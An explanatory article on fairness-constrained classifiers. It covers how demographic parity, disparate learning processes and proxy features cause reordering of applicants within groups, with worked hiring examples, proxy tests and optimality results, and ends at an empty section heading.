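# Fairness-aware classifiers and correlated proxies: the evidence from hiring and admissions data

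## Selecting people under a parity constraint

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each case to a class, such as "invite" or "reject", after being fitted to past cases with recorded outcomes. Employers, universities and lenders can use classifiers to sort applicants, but their past decisions may have favoured one sex or racial group, and a classifier fitted to records of those decisions tends to repeat the pattern. Fairness-aware classification therefore aims for accuracy subject to a condition on how the classifier treats different groups. One common condition is demographic parity, which requires the classifier to select the same share of each group.

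A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that the law or the designer restricts as a basis for decisions. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about a protected attribute. Examples include a first name, a field of study and a gap in employment.

### One pool, two selection rates

Suppose ten men and ten women apply for eight jobs. A model scores each applicant, and the employer hires everyone who scores 70 or more.

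| Group | Scores | Selected at a cutoff of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 91, 86, 82, 77, 74, 71, 63, 58, 51, 44 | 6 of 10 |
| Women | 88, 79, 68, 66, 61, 57, 52, 48, 42, 37 | 2 of 10 |

The selection rate is 60% for men and 20% for women, so the selection-rate gap is 40 percentage points. The p% rule uses the disadvantaged group's rate as a percentage of the other group's, which here is 20/60, or 33%. Under demographic parity, the gap is zero and the p% figure is 100%.

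The usual benchmark for p is 80, which comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment regulation. Under this rule, a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as a sign of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The pool above falls far short of 80%. Moving one post from a man to a woman would raise the ratio to 60%, and moving two would raise it to 100%. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. The plan alone does not change the law, and computer scientists can keep using the ratio even if the guidelines are rescinded.

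The gap can shrink while the ratio stays the same. If the employer raises the cutoff to 80, three men and one woman get in. The gap halves to 20 points, but the ratio stays at 33% because hiring has halved for both groups. *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (2015) reports something similar in trained classifiers. Without access to the protected attribute, models fitted to discriminatory data tended to accept fewer people. This narrowed the raw gap, but the discrimination remained under a measure that accounted for acceptance rates.

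Papers also define the ratio slightly differently. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, always divide the disadvantaged group's rate by the other group's, so the ratio exceeds 100% when a rule overshoots parity. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, use the smaller of the two possible ratios, so their figure cannot exceed 100%.

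Neither measure depends on which members of each group are selected. With eight posts and ten applicants of each sex, parity means choosing four men and four women, and there are 44,100 ways to do so. Choosing either the top four or the bottom four of each group would satisfy the condition.

### Why deleting the protected attribute does not equalise rates

Those scores can differ between men and women even if the model never had access to anyone's sex. If men in the pool have more years of experience on average, and the model gives higher scores for experience, then men will score higher on average. If past managers simply preferred men, a model fitted to their decisions will give weight to whatever features distinguished the people they hired, and some of those features will be proxies for sex.

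Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, measured how much discrimination remains after removing the protected attribute. They fitted a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, to four public datasets with and without that attribute.

| Dataset | Gap with the attribute (points) | Gap without it (points) | Share of the gap that remains |
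|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census of 2001 | 34.9 | 17.9 | 51% |
| German credit | 11.1 | 9.3 | 84% |
| Communities and crimes | 40.1 | 38.1 | 95% |
| Census income | 16.5 | 16.7 | 101% |

Only in the Dutch data, where the task was to predict who held a prestigious occupation, did deletion make much difference, and even there about 18 points remained. The census income result is easy to understand from the list of features. The task is to predict whether an American earns more than $50,000 a year, and one of the remaining columns records relationship type, with "husband" and "wife" among its values. Anyone who deletes the sex column has left the sex of many married people in the next one. (The communities data describes places and not individuals, so it is weaker evidence about selecting people.)

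A designer could also delete the proxies. Kamiran and Calders used this as their baseline, removing the features most correlated with sex one at a time, and both accuracy and the gap fell. A feature correlated with sex is often correlated with the outcome too.

### Changing the data, the training or the decisions

Methods for closing the gap fall into three groups, depending on whether the designer intervenes before, during or after training.

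Massaging is a well-known method of the kind that alters the training data. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey that lists 123 publications on changing training data, calls it a popular approach to relabelling. The designer switches the recorded outcomes of a few past cases until the groups have equal rates of success in the data, and then trains an ordinary classifier on the altered records. Kamiran and Calders work through an example with ten job applicants, in which four of five men and two of five women have a positive outcome. The number of pairs to switch is the gap multiplied by the sizes of the two groups and divided by the size of the whole pool:

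$$M = \frac{0.4 \times 5 \times 5}{10} = 1$$

To pick the pair, they first fit a model that estimates each applicant's probability of success. They then relabel the rejected woman with the highest estimate (40%) as a success and the successful man with the lowest estimate (69%) as a rejection. Choosing the cases nearest the borderline keeps the loss of accuracy small because the model was least certain about them.

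After the switch, each sex has three successes out of five. But the woman in this pair is listed as native and the man as non-native, so positive outcomes rise from five of six to six of six among native applicants and fall from one of four to none of four among non-native applicants. The example shows that a correction for one attribute can disadvantage people who share another. It doesn't show how often this happens, because it uses a toy dataset built to explain a calculation.

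Milder versions leave the labels unchanged. Reweighing gives more weight to successful women and rejected men during training, and less to rejected women and successful men. Preferential sampling duplicates some borderline cases and drops others. On the census income data, it cut the gap from 17.93 points to 0.11 for a classifier that classifies each person by the seven most similar past cases. Kamiran and Calders describe the loss of accuracy as modest.

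A designer can instead leave the data as it is and put a constraint or a penalty into the training. The obvious constraint would be the p% rule itself, but it is awkward to optimise. The ratio changes only when somebody crosses the line between acceptance and rejection, so small adjustments to the model usually have no effect on it and give the algorithm nothing to follow. Zafar and colleagues substitute a smoother quantity. Let $z_i$ be 1 if person $i$ is a woman and 0 if a man, let $\bar z$ be the average of $z$ over all $N$ people, and let $d(x_i)$ be the distance of that person's features from the decision boundary, positive on the side of acceptance. The algorithm then looks for the most accurate classifier that satisfies

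$$-c \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,d(x_i) \le c$$

The middle term is the covariance between the protected attribute and the distance from the boundary. The designer chooses $c$, and a smaller $c$ means a stricter constraint. The penalty version moves the covariance term into the objective, with a penalty for each unit of covariance.

In the pool of twenty, women average 10.2 points below the cutoff of 70 and men 0.3 points below it. Because the groups are the same size, the covariance is a quarter of the difference between those averages, or about −2.5. Bringing it to zero equalises the averages, but not necessarily the selection rates. Zafar and colleagues found that lower covariance went with a higher p% figure in their data, though they note that this relation is empirical and that they have no exact mapping between the two.

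Their experiments also show that the same constraint can change decisions in different ways on different data. On census income data, the constrained classifiers shifted some men to the negative class and some women to the positive one. On records from a bank's marketing campaign, where the protected group was clients aged 25 to 60, the classifiers reached parity only by taking positive predictions away from clients outside that age range, because this reduced accuracy less. Partly in response, the authors offer a variant that lets the designer shield chosen individuals from losing a favourable decision. On the same datasets, shielding everyone in the non-protected group who already had a positive prediction lowered accuracy at a given level of parity.

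The remaining family of methods adjusts the decisions after scoring, without changing the data or the model. The standard method is per-group thresholds, which leave everyone's score unchanged but give each group its own cutoff. A cutoff of 75 for men and 65 for women fills the eight posts with four of each. The women who scored 68 and 66 replace the men who scored 74 and 71. No one overtakes a higher-scoring member of the same sex. Lipton and colleagues prove that, if the scores are correct probabilities of success, no other rule with the same selection rates is more accurate.

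### Disparate learning processes

Per-group thresholds are simpler than massaging or covariance methods, but they require the employer to know each applicant's sex and hold men and women to openly different standards. A rule that takes the protected attribute as an input at the time of decision is group-aware. Kamiran and Calders considered separate cutoffs and decided against them for this reason. They feared that using the attribute could amount to reverse discrimination, for which a decision-maker might be legally accountable, and they thought it contradictory to consult a person's sex in order to make decisions independent of sex.

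They wanted a group-blind rule, one that does not take the protected attribute as an input, that would still select from each group at equal rates. A training method that aims at this is called a disparate learning process (DLP). It takes the features, outcomes and protected attributes of past cases and returns a classifier that uses only the features. Massaging is a DLP if the final classifier omits the attribute. The covariance constraint also qualifies, because the distance from the boundary depends only on the other features. The employer needs to know the sex of the people in the training records, but not the sex of current applicants.

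The motive was largely legal, as was the vocabulary. In American employment law, disparate treatment means intentional discrimination. It covers decisions based openly on a protected characteristic and the deliberate use of a proxy for one, as with literacy tests for voters. Disparate impact occurs when a practice looks neutral but has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. Zafar and colleagues aimed to avoid both at once.

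Lipton and colleagues name two conditions that a programmer can check, both narrower than the legal concepts of disparate treatment and disparate impact. Treatment parity holds when the classifier does not take the protected attribute as an input. Impact parity, which is the same as demographic parity, holds when selection rates are equal across groups. Every disparate learning process (DLP) achieves treatment parity by definition, but a court might still find disparate treatment because the law considers intent and proxies, which the technical definition leaves out. A classifier that fails impact parity does not necessarily cause unlawful disparate impact, since an employer may be able to justify the difference by business necessity.

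### Who changes places

A group-blind rule cannot set different cutoffs for men and women. To bring their selection rates together, it has to give more weight to features that are more common among women, or less weight to features that are more common among men.

Suppose the eight posts are in computing, and that seven of the women (those scoring 88, 68, 66, 61, 57, 52 and 42) and two of the men (those scoring 63 and 51) specialised in human-computer interaction. A rule that adds 20 points for this specialism brings the average score to 73.8 for women and 73.7 for men, so the covariance is almost zero. With a single cutoff of 80, the rule selects four men and four women, as the per-group thresholds did.

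| Rule | Lose a post | Gain a post |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs of 75 for men and 65 for women | Men with 74 and 71 | Women with 68 and 66 |
| 20 points for the specialism, one cutoff of 80 | Men with 77, 74 and 71; woman with 79 | Women with 68, 66 and 61; man with 63 |

Twice as many people change places. A woman loses the post she had under the original rule, while a woman who scored 18 points lower gets in. A man who scored 63 moves ahead of three men who scored higher. Such a change in ranking among members of the same group is called a within-group reordering.

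These numbers are invented, but researchers have worried about the mechanism. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes a DLP that reaches parity by favouring people in sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and disadvantaging people in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. The paper argues that such a rule may amplify the injustice it was meant to address because of the incentives it creates.

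Whether the woman with 79 has grounds for complaint depends partly on how well the scores measure suitability for the job. If past managers undervalued human-computer interaction, the extra points might correct a mistake. If the specialism is irrelevant to the job, she has lost a post for resembling the men in the pool. The selection rates are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires finding out which applicants change places when the rates become equal, and which features cause the change.

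## What has to be shown before a proxy effect is established

The reason the woman who scored 79 lost her post is clear from the rule, which gave 20 points for a specialism and set a single cutoff of 80. But a trained classifier may combine hundreds of features, and even its designer may not know which of them closed the gap.

A hidden proxy effect is a change in who is selected that occurs because a fairness intervention reaches parity through proxies. Anyone who reports one is claiming that the features can reveal group membership (capacity), that the classifier's decisions depend on that information (use), that different people are selected within each group (selection), and that the fairness intervention caused this change, rather than chance, a shift in the overall selection rate or the repair of biased labels (attribution). Each of these four claims needs its own evidence. For example,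 a postcode may predict race in a model that ignores postcodes, and a model may use a proxy and still select the same people from each group.

Capacity is the easiest of the four to establish. A group-blind classifier can select men and women at different rates, beyond chance variation, only if its features carry some information about sex. Designers usually turn to a disparate learning process (DLP) after finding such a gap.

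### Definitions of a proxy

Researchers disagree about what the word "proxy" covers. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) identifies seven elements that recur in the published definitions in different combinations. Some researchers call any feature that correlates with race a proxy for it. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues reserve the word for features that are causally downstream of the protected attribute. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz speak of proxy discrimination only when a feature is useful to the decision-maker because of its link to the protected attribute. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's policy, as Tschantz describes it, was to bring disparate impact cases only where the overall outcomes also differed between groups.

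In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) require both association and causal influence. They look inside the model for an intermediate result, such as "lives in area 1 or area 2", that correlates strongly with a protected attribute such as race and can change the decision. The result has to predict the attribute and be predictable from it.

A case adapted from their paper shows how the definitions differ. A bank receives applications from four areas of equal size. Nearly all applicants are white in two of them and black in the other two. In each area, half of the applicants are keen to borrow and half are lukewarm. The bank can approve half of all applicants by lottery, by accepting everyone from one white area and one black area, or by accepting the keen applicants from the white areas and the lukewarm ones from the black areas.

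| What the definition requires | Lottery | One white area and one black area | Keen from white areas, lukewarm from black areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area predicts race | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Area predicts race and influences decisions | Not flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| An intermediate result predicts race, race predicts it, and it influences decisions | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
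| All of the above, and approval rates differ by race | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |

Datta and colleagues' definition is in the third row. When the bank picks one white area and one black area, it could have worked out applicants' race from their addresses. It did not, because an applicant's race is unrelated to whether the address is on the approved list. When the bank treats keen and lukewarm applicants differently by area, it does sort them by race. Equal approval rates hide this sorting, but most of the money still goes to white borrowers because lukewarm applicants are less likely to take up a loan.

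A classifier trained for demographic parity is designed to select from each group at the same rate, so a definition that requires unequal outcomes will exclude a hidden proxy effect, no matter how many people switch between selection and rejection. A definition based on association alone is too broad, because it includes even the lottery.

Showing both association and influence does not settle whether the use is wrong. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the allele behind sickle cell anaemia. The result correlates with race, and a model that predicts the disease will certainly use it, but it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race when it bears directly on the disease. Datta and colleagues leave that judgement to a person, and their method only identifies the cases to judge.

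These definitions also need some adapting to fit a DLP, which Tschantz sets aside. Under a DLP, the proxy favours the disadvantaged group on average, whereas the usual concern is that a proxy works against the group it stands for. A DLP's proxy can still harm members of the disadvantaged group who lack the proxy trait.

### Measuring capacity

The most direct way to measure capacity is to train a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from the other features. Its performance is often reported as an AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. In the pool of twenty, seven of ten women and two of ten men have the specialism, so the specialism alone gives an AUC of 0.75. In the graduate admissions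 data that Lipton and colleagues used, all the features together gave only 0.59.

Whether a test finds a proxy depends on the classifier used to predict group membership from the features. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) advises using the same type of model as the one that makes the decisions, because features can reveal a group jointly when none does so alone. Its example is a boys' school that began to admit girls. Neither the school's name nor a graduate's age is a good predictor of sex alone, but the name and an early enough graduation year together identify a man. The result also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that correlates with race in Atlanta but not in Georgia as a whole, and asks whether it is a proxy in a hiring tool sold everywhere.

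Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the pool, knowing whether an applicant has the specialism removes about 19% of the uncertainty about the applicant's sex. Weerts and colleagues computed mutual information on the census income data, where 0 means that two variables are independent. The highest score was 0.271, between relationship type and sex. Two relationship types identified sex almost perfectly: 19,715 of the 19,716 people listed as "husband" were men, and 2,328 of the 2,331 listed as "wife" were women. The score looks moderate because the other relationship types include many people of both sexes, which lowers the average.

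Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for such concentrations. It divides a feature's values into regions, finds the region where members of a group make up the largest share, and flags the feature if that share reaches a threshold:

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the group's share of the whole population, and $B$ is the strength of evidence required: how many times more common the region's values must be inside the group than outside it. Sharma uses $B = 19$ for illustration. For a group that makes up half the population,

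$$T = \frac{19 \times 0.5}{0.5 + 19 \times 0.5} = 0.95$$

and for a group that makes up 3% of it,

$$T = \frac{19 \times 0.03}{0.97 + 19 \times 0.03} \approx 0.37$$

Relative to each group's overall share, a region where 37% of people belong to the rare group is as revealing as one where 95% belong to the common group. A flat 95% threshold would require values 614 times more common inside the rare group than outside it, so proxies for small minorities would almost never meet it.

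Sharma also built artificial features to compare the measures. One had a narrow range of values that occurred mostly in a group that was 20% of the population. At one setting, group members made up 86% of the people in the most revealing region, above the threshold of 83%, but the AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. An average measure can therefore be low even when a feature reveals some people's group membership with high probability.

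The specialism in the pool of twenty is 3.5 times as common among women as among men, and women make up 78% of those who have it. That is well below the 95% threshold at $B = 19$. With $B = 3$, which Sharma used on Californian census data, the threshold drops to 75% and the test flags the specialism. Whoever runs the test chooses $B$. The test also examines features one at a time, so it would miss the school and the graduation year. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace, funded the research and has patent applications pending on some of the methods.

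Lenders in the United States have screened features for years without an agreed measure. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors, and heard that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables and bar the red ones from models. The interviewees described no common cutoff for acceptable correlation. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) proposes a legal test under which the law should prefer, between two equally accurate decision tools, the one whose variables have the weakest total proxy power. Tools with similar but not identical results are harder to rank, and Fagan suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on proxy power over time.

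A tool's power as a proxy for sex is a poor guide to how much it reorders candidates of the same sex. Suppose every woman in the pool had the specialism and no man did. Adding 20 points for it would then work exactly like a lower cutoff for women, and nobody would overtake a higher-scoring member of the same sex. The reordering in the actual pool comes from the three women who lack the specialism and the two men who have it.

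### Testing whether the model uses the proxy

A feature that could act as a proxy may have no effect on decisions. Weerts and colleagues point out that a model penalised for complexity may drop a proxy when other features are more informative. To test whether a feature affects decisions, an investigator can change it, hold everything else fixed and see whether the decision changes.

Datta and colleagues measure this by replacing the suspected proxy's value with that of a randomly drawn person and recording how often the decision changes. In the pool, the 20 points can change the decision only for the eight applicants who score between 60 and 79. A random draw changes the specialism of each about half the time, so on average four of the twenty decisions change, and the influence is 0.20. Datta and colleagues' measure of association divides mutual information by the total uncertainty about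 the feature and the attribute together, so a perfect two-way match gives 1. For specialism and sex, it is 0.11. The investigator sets a minimum for each measure, and a feature counts as a proxy in use when it meets both.

Changing one input at a time misses the effects that input has through other inputs. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives heavy weight to years of programming experience and almost none to an applicant's degree subject. Editing only the subject on an application barely changes the model's output. But people who study software engineering start programming earlier, so studying a different subject would have led to different experience and perhaps a different decision. Kilbertus and colleagues count such indirect effects, while the measure from Datta and colleagues leaves them out.

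Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's input–output behaviour can meet four requirements that all sound reasonable. The definition should cover a model that uses the protected attribute itself, and should still cover it if a perfect predictor of the attribute takes the attribute's place. It should ignore inputs that have no effect, and it should exclude any model whose inputs are independent of the attribute. Such a definition fails because a proxy's effect can cancel out when the step that computes the proxy and the step that uses it are merged into a single function. Datta and colleagues therefore search the program itself, expression by expression, which requires full access to the model. The search can still miss many weak proxies that matter only in combination.

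For investigators without that access, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*, offer a test that links whether the non-sensitive features can predict a sensitive trait to whether the decision model uses that information. They train a separate classifier to predict, say, sex from those features. For each woman the decision model rejects, they generate slightly altered profiles that the model would accept, then check whether the separate classifier classifies these profiles as male. They compare the share of altered profiles whose predicted sex changes between groups.

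A high share means that the changes that win approval also make an applicant look more male. That could be discrimination, or it could be that men in the data have longer job tenure and tenure does predict repayment, so adding tenure both improves the application and shifts the predicted sex. The paper calls a switch in predicted sex a possible warning sign, which seems about right.

### Comparing who gets in

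The claim about selection is the simplest to check for anyone who has the lists of applicants selected by the constrained and unconstrained classifiers. The investigator runs both classifiers on the same applicants and compares the decisions within each group.

The number of changed decisions includes both reordering within each sex and the changes that parity itself requires. Counting only the pairs in which someone gets in ahead of a higher-scoring member of the same sex isolates the reordering. The specialism rule produces six such pairs, because the man with 63 gets in ahead of the men with 77, 74 and 71, and the women with 68, 66 and 61 each get in ahead of the woman with 79. Per-group thresholds produce none. This count uses the original scores as the standard, so any flaws in those scores also affect the count.

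### Controls for rival explanations

Even if a study shows that proxies can predict group membership, that the classifier uses them, and that its selections changed, something other than the parity requirement may have caused the changes. Five controls address the main alternative explanations.

The overall selection rate should be the same under both classifiers. If a constrained model accepts more people, many decisions change for reasons that have nothing to do with proxies. This happened when Lipton and colleagues applied Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint to credit card data. The share of people predicted to default rose from 10% to 21% among women and from 12% to 25% among men, a net change of more than a tenth of the people tested. Parity did not improve, as the p% figure fell from 88% to 85%. Fixing the number of posts and filling them from the top of each model's ranking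 rules out a change in the selection rate as the explanation.

A study also needs to control for chance. Retraining the same model with a different random seed may change some decisions without any fairness intervention, and the share that changes is the retraining baseline. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) fitted 100 models of the same type to different resamples of one set of criminal justice records. All 100 gave the same prediction for one person but split evenly on another, whose outcome would depend entirely on which model was used. Resampling tests a broader kind of chance than changing the seed. For some simple models it is also the only informative test, since a fully fitted logistic regression gives the same answer whatever the seed.

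If a fairness constraint changes 7% of decisions but retraining alone changes 6%, the 7% is weak evidence of a proxy effect. The direction of the changes helps distinguish the constraint's effect from that of retraining, because random changes are unlikely to fall mainly on women whose features resemble men's.

To tie the changes to a particular feature, the investigator has to remove the suspected proxy and see whether the reordering goes away. Tschantz distinguishes between blanking out the feature in a finished model, for instance by giving everyone the average value, and deleting it and training again. The first tests whether that model depends on the feature, and the second tests whether the training procedure does. If the reordering disappears, the feature was probably responsible. If it persists after retraining, the feature may still have been responsible in the original model, because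 the new model may use a substitute. Tschantz notes that ridge regression, a common method for fitting linear models, splits the weight equally between two interchangeable features but puts all of it on one if the other is absent. Deleting one of the pair would then leave the decisions almost unchanged.

Lenders already do something like this. Most of the participants who described their methods to Black and colleagues said they look for less discriminatory models mainly by dropping one feature at a time and retraining. But features that correlate less obviously with a group can matter too. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion to their paper on discrimination, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues found more proxy uses in a simulated financial services application by searching the model than by eliminating the features associated with the protected attribute.

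A comparison with per-group thresholds separates the effect of parity from the effect of reaching it with a group-blind rule. Any rule that gives four of the eight posts to women must take posts from at least two of the six men who had them, so proxies do not cause those two losses. Per-group thresholds make only the necessary changes, replacing two men with two women. The specialism rule has the same selection rates, but it also swaps the man with 77 for the man with 63 and the woman with 79 for the woman with 61. Those two extra swaps are the effect of group-blindness. The thresholds must match the selection rates that the DLP achieved, even if it fell short of parity, or the comparison will mix the two effects again.

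The reordering might still be repairing a bias in past managers' decisions. Only labels known to be correct can rule this out, and real hiring records rarely have them. Researchers can instead corrupt the labels deliberately and treat the originals as correct, as Lipton and colleagues did with admissions decisions. But the originals are correct only in the sense that nobody has tampered with them, since they still record what a group of reviewers thought. If the researchers mark down women at random, extra points for the specialism cannot be the right remedy, because the specialism has no part in the bias. Extra points might be exactly the right remedy if real managers marked down the specialism itself, but this experiment would not reveal that.

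## What the mathematics of group-blind parity implies

### Why separate cutoffs cost the least

In the pool of twenty, per-group thresholds and the specialism rule both hire four men and four women, but the thresholds select applicants with higher scores on average. If each score is the percentage chance that the applicant will succeed in the job, the eight highest scorers would include 6.48 successful hires on average. Cutoffs of 75 for men and 65 for women would give 6.37, which is 0.11 fewer. The specialism rule, which adds 20 points for human-computer interaction, would give 6.05, a further 0.32 fewer.

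Lipton and colleagues prove that per-group thresholds can never lose such a comparison. Their proof starts from a formula for accuracy. Let $p(x,z)$ be the probability that a person with features $x$ in group $z$ has a positive label, and let $d$ be 1 if the rule accepts that person and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = P(Y=0) + 2\,E\big[d\,(p(X,Z)-\tfrac12)\big]$$

where $Y$ is the label and $E$ is an average over the population. The first term is the accuracy of rejecting everyone. Each acceptance then adds or subtracts something, depending on how far that person's probability lies above or below one half. Once a parity constraint has settled what share of each group to accept, the most accurate choice is to take the people with the highest probabilities in each group. A separate cutoff for each group does exactly this.

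The result (their Proposition 3) holds whether the constraint caps the selection-rate gap or sets a minimum p% figure. The cutoffs may differ, because the most accurate pair of selection rates under one constraint may not be the most accurate under the other. Their Theorem 4 compares these cutoffs with any disparate learning process (DLP) that has the same selection rates. Both rules accept the same number of people in each group, so for each person the DLP accepts below the group's cutoff, it rejects someone above it. Each such swap lowers expected accuracy, so the two rules are equally accurate only if they make the same decisions.

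The proof assumes that the designer knows the true probabilities and that these are spread continuously between 0 and 1, so that no block of people ties at a cutoff. "Accurate" here means in agreement with the recorded labels, regardless of who recorded them or why. Under these conditions, the result still holds if the designer adds a rule that nobody in the disadvantaged group may lose a favourable decision. For exact parity, it also holds when the number of acceptances is fixed.

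A group-blind rule can tie with per-group thresholds, and this happens in the pool of twenty. With 11 points for the specialism and a cutoff of 76, the rule picks the same eight people as the per-group thresholds. The 20-point bonus was chosen to equalise the average scores of men and women, and it moves more people than equal hiring requires. So the woman with 79 lost her post because of the size of the bonus, and not group-blindness alone. The designer could not count on finding such a bonus in a large population, because of the form of the best group-blind rule.

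### The best rule that cannot see the group

The advantaged group $a$ and the disadvantaged group $b$ make up shares $p_a$ and $p_b$ of the population. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability of a positive label given the features alone. The accuracy formula stays the same, except that $\eta(x)$ replaces $p(x,z)$.

The constraint is harder to write down, because a group-blind rule cannot count women directly. It can only accept or reject everyone with features $x$, of whom a fraction $P(b|x)$ belong to group $b$. The selection rate of group $b$ is therefore the average of $d(X)\,P(b|X)$ divided by $p_b$, and likewise for group $a$. Parity means that the two rates are equal:

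$$E\left[d(X)\left(\frac{P(b|X)}{p_b}-\frac{P(a|X)}{p_a}\right)\right]=0$$

The standard way to maximise one quantity while holding another at zero is to combine them, with a multiplier $\lambda$ that puts a price on the second. The designer then maximises

$$E\left[d(X)\left(\eta(X)-\tfrac12+\lambda\left[\frac{P(b|X)}{p_b}-\frac{P(a|X)}{p_a}\right]\right)\right]$$

The decision about each $x$ affects only its own contribution to this average. The best rule therefore accepts exactly those people for whom

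$$\eta(x)-\tfrac12+\lambda\left[\frac{P(b|x)}{p_b}-\frac{P(a|x)}{p_a}\right]>0$$

At $\lambda=0$ this is the unconstrained rule, which selects too few people from group $b$ to satisfy parity. Raising $\lambda$ narrows the gap between the groups' selection rates, and the designer stops when the rates are equal.

No other group-blind rule with equal rates can be more accurate. A rival cannot score higher on the combined quantity, because the rule above already accepts every positive contribution and no negative one. The part multiplied by $\lambda$ averages to zero for both rules, since both satisfy parity. Only accuracy is left, so the rival cannot be ahead on that either. (If the number of posts is fixed, a second multiplier replaces one half with some other constant and the argument goes through unchanged.)

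The term in square brackets estimates the attribute that the rule is not given. It is positive when the features are more common in group $b$, negative when they are more common in group $a$, and zero when they are equally common in both. Suppose the groups are men and women in equal numbers and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If $q$ is the chance that someone with these features is female, the term equals $4q-2$, and each person's cutoff depends on this value.

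| Chance of being female, given the features | Bonus or penalty | Cutoff for η |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | −0.08 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | +0.08 | 0.42 |
| 1 | +0.20 | 0.30 |

A woman with a 0.55 chance of success, whose features give a 0.3 chance of being female, has a total of 0.55 − 0.50 − 0.08 = −0.03, so the rule rejects her. Another woman with a 0.45 chance of success, whose features give a 0.7 chance of being female, has a total of 0.45 − 0.50 + 0.08 = 0.03, so the rule accepts her. The unconstrained rule would have decided both cases the other way. The rule would also accept a man with the second woman's features, since the calculation never uses anyone's actual sex.

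Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023), in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, prove the result for any number of groups, replacing the bracket with the weighted probabilities of belonging to each group. They assume only that no block of people ties at the cutoff. In their words, the optimal classifier "tries to guess the value of the sensitive attribute". The bonuses and penalties average to zero over the population, so the average cutoff stays at one half.

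Other papers have derived similar rules in different ways. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, had already shown that the best classifier under such constraints applies a cutoff that varies from case to case. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most powerful statistical test, and also covers decisions made when the protected attribute is unavailable. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the analysis to several protected attributes, such as sex and race. The cutoff in that setting depends on a weighted sum of the probabilities of belonging to each combination of groups.

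### How much the features reveal

The better the features identify the group, the closer a group-blind rule can come to per-group thresholds. If they identify it perfectly, the chance of being female is always 0 or 1, and only the top and bottom rows of the table apply. Men then need 0.70 and women 0.30, just as under openly separate cutoffs. Lipton and colleagues show that if a function $g(x)$ recovers the attribute $z$, any rule $f(x,z)$ can be rewritten as $f(x,g(x))$, which takes only the features as inputs. They see no reason for the second version to be less legally suspect than the first.

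At the other extreme, when the features carry no information about the group, the bracketed term is zero for everyone and there is no gap to correct.

Most data lies between these extremes, and a single dataset can contain both strong and weak clues to a person's group. In the census income data, where "husband" and "wife" almost always reveal a person's sex, the best group-blind rule would in effect apply a men's cutoff to husbands and a women's cutoff to wives. An unmarried man and an unmarried woman with the same features would share one cutoff, which would depend on the share of people with those features who are women.

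Removing proxies from the data can lower the best accuracy a classifier can reach at parity. Adding a feature can never lower that accuracy, because the rule can ignore it, and even a feature with no bearing on the job can raise it by helping the model predict sex. Lipton and colleagues point out that DLPs therefore give designers an incentive to add such features. If the strongest proxies are barred, as lenders do with their red lists, a parity-constrained model has to rely on weaker ones and may misjudge group membership more often.

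Why not simply guess each applicant's sex and apply the matching cutoff? Gaucher and colleagues note that this generally fails to achieve parity. Imagine a large population with the same distribution of scores as the pool of twenty, and a guess that is wrong for one man in five and one woman in five, whatever their scores. With the correct sex, cutoffs of 75 and 65 would select 40% of each. But a fifth of the men now face the women's cutoff, which 60% of men pass, and a fifth of the women face the men's cutoff, which only 20% of women pass. The selection rates become

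$$0.8\times 40\%+0.2\times 60\%=44\%\quad\text{for men}$$

$$0.8\times 40\%+0.2\times 20\%=36\%\quad\text{for women}$$

The designer could equalize the selection rates by pushing the cutoffs further apart, but this would still treat a 51% guess about group membership like a 99% guess. The best rule scales the bonus to the strength of the evidence.

Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, tested the guessing method on artificial data and found that it preserved the unconstrained model's gap between the groups. They also show that if the designer gives the model an imperfect record of the attribute as an extra feature, the best rule lies between the group-blind and group-aware rules, and moves towards the group-aware rule as the record becomes more reliable.

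### When reordering becomes unavoidable

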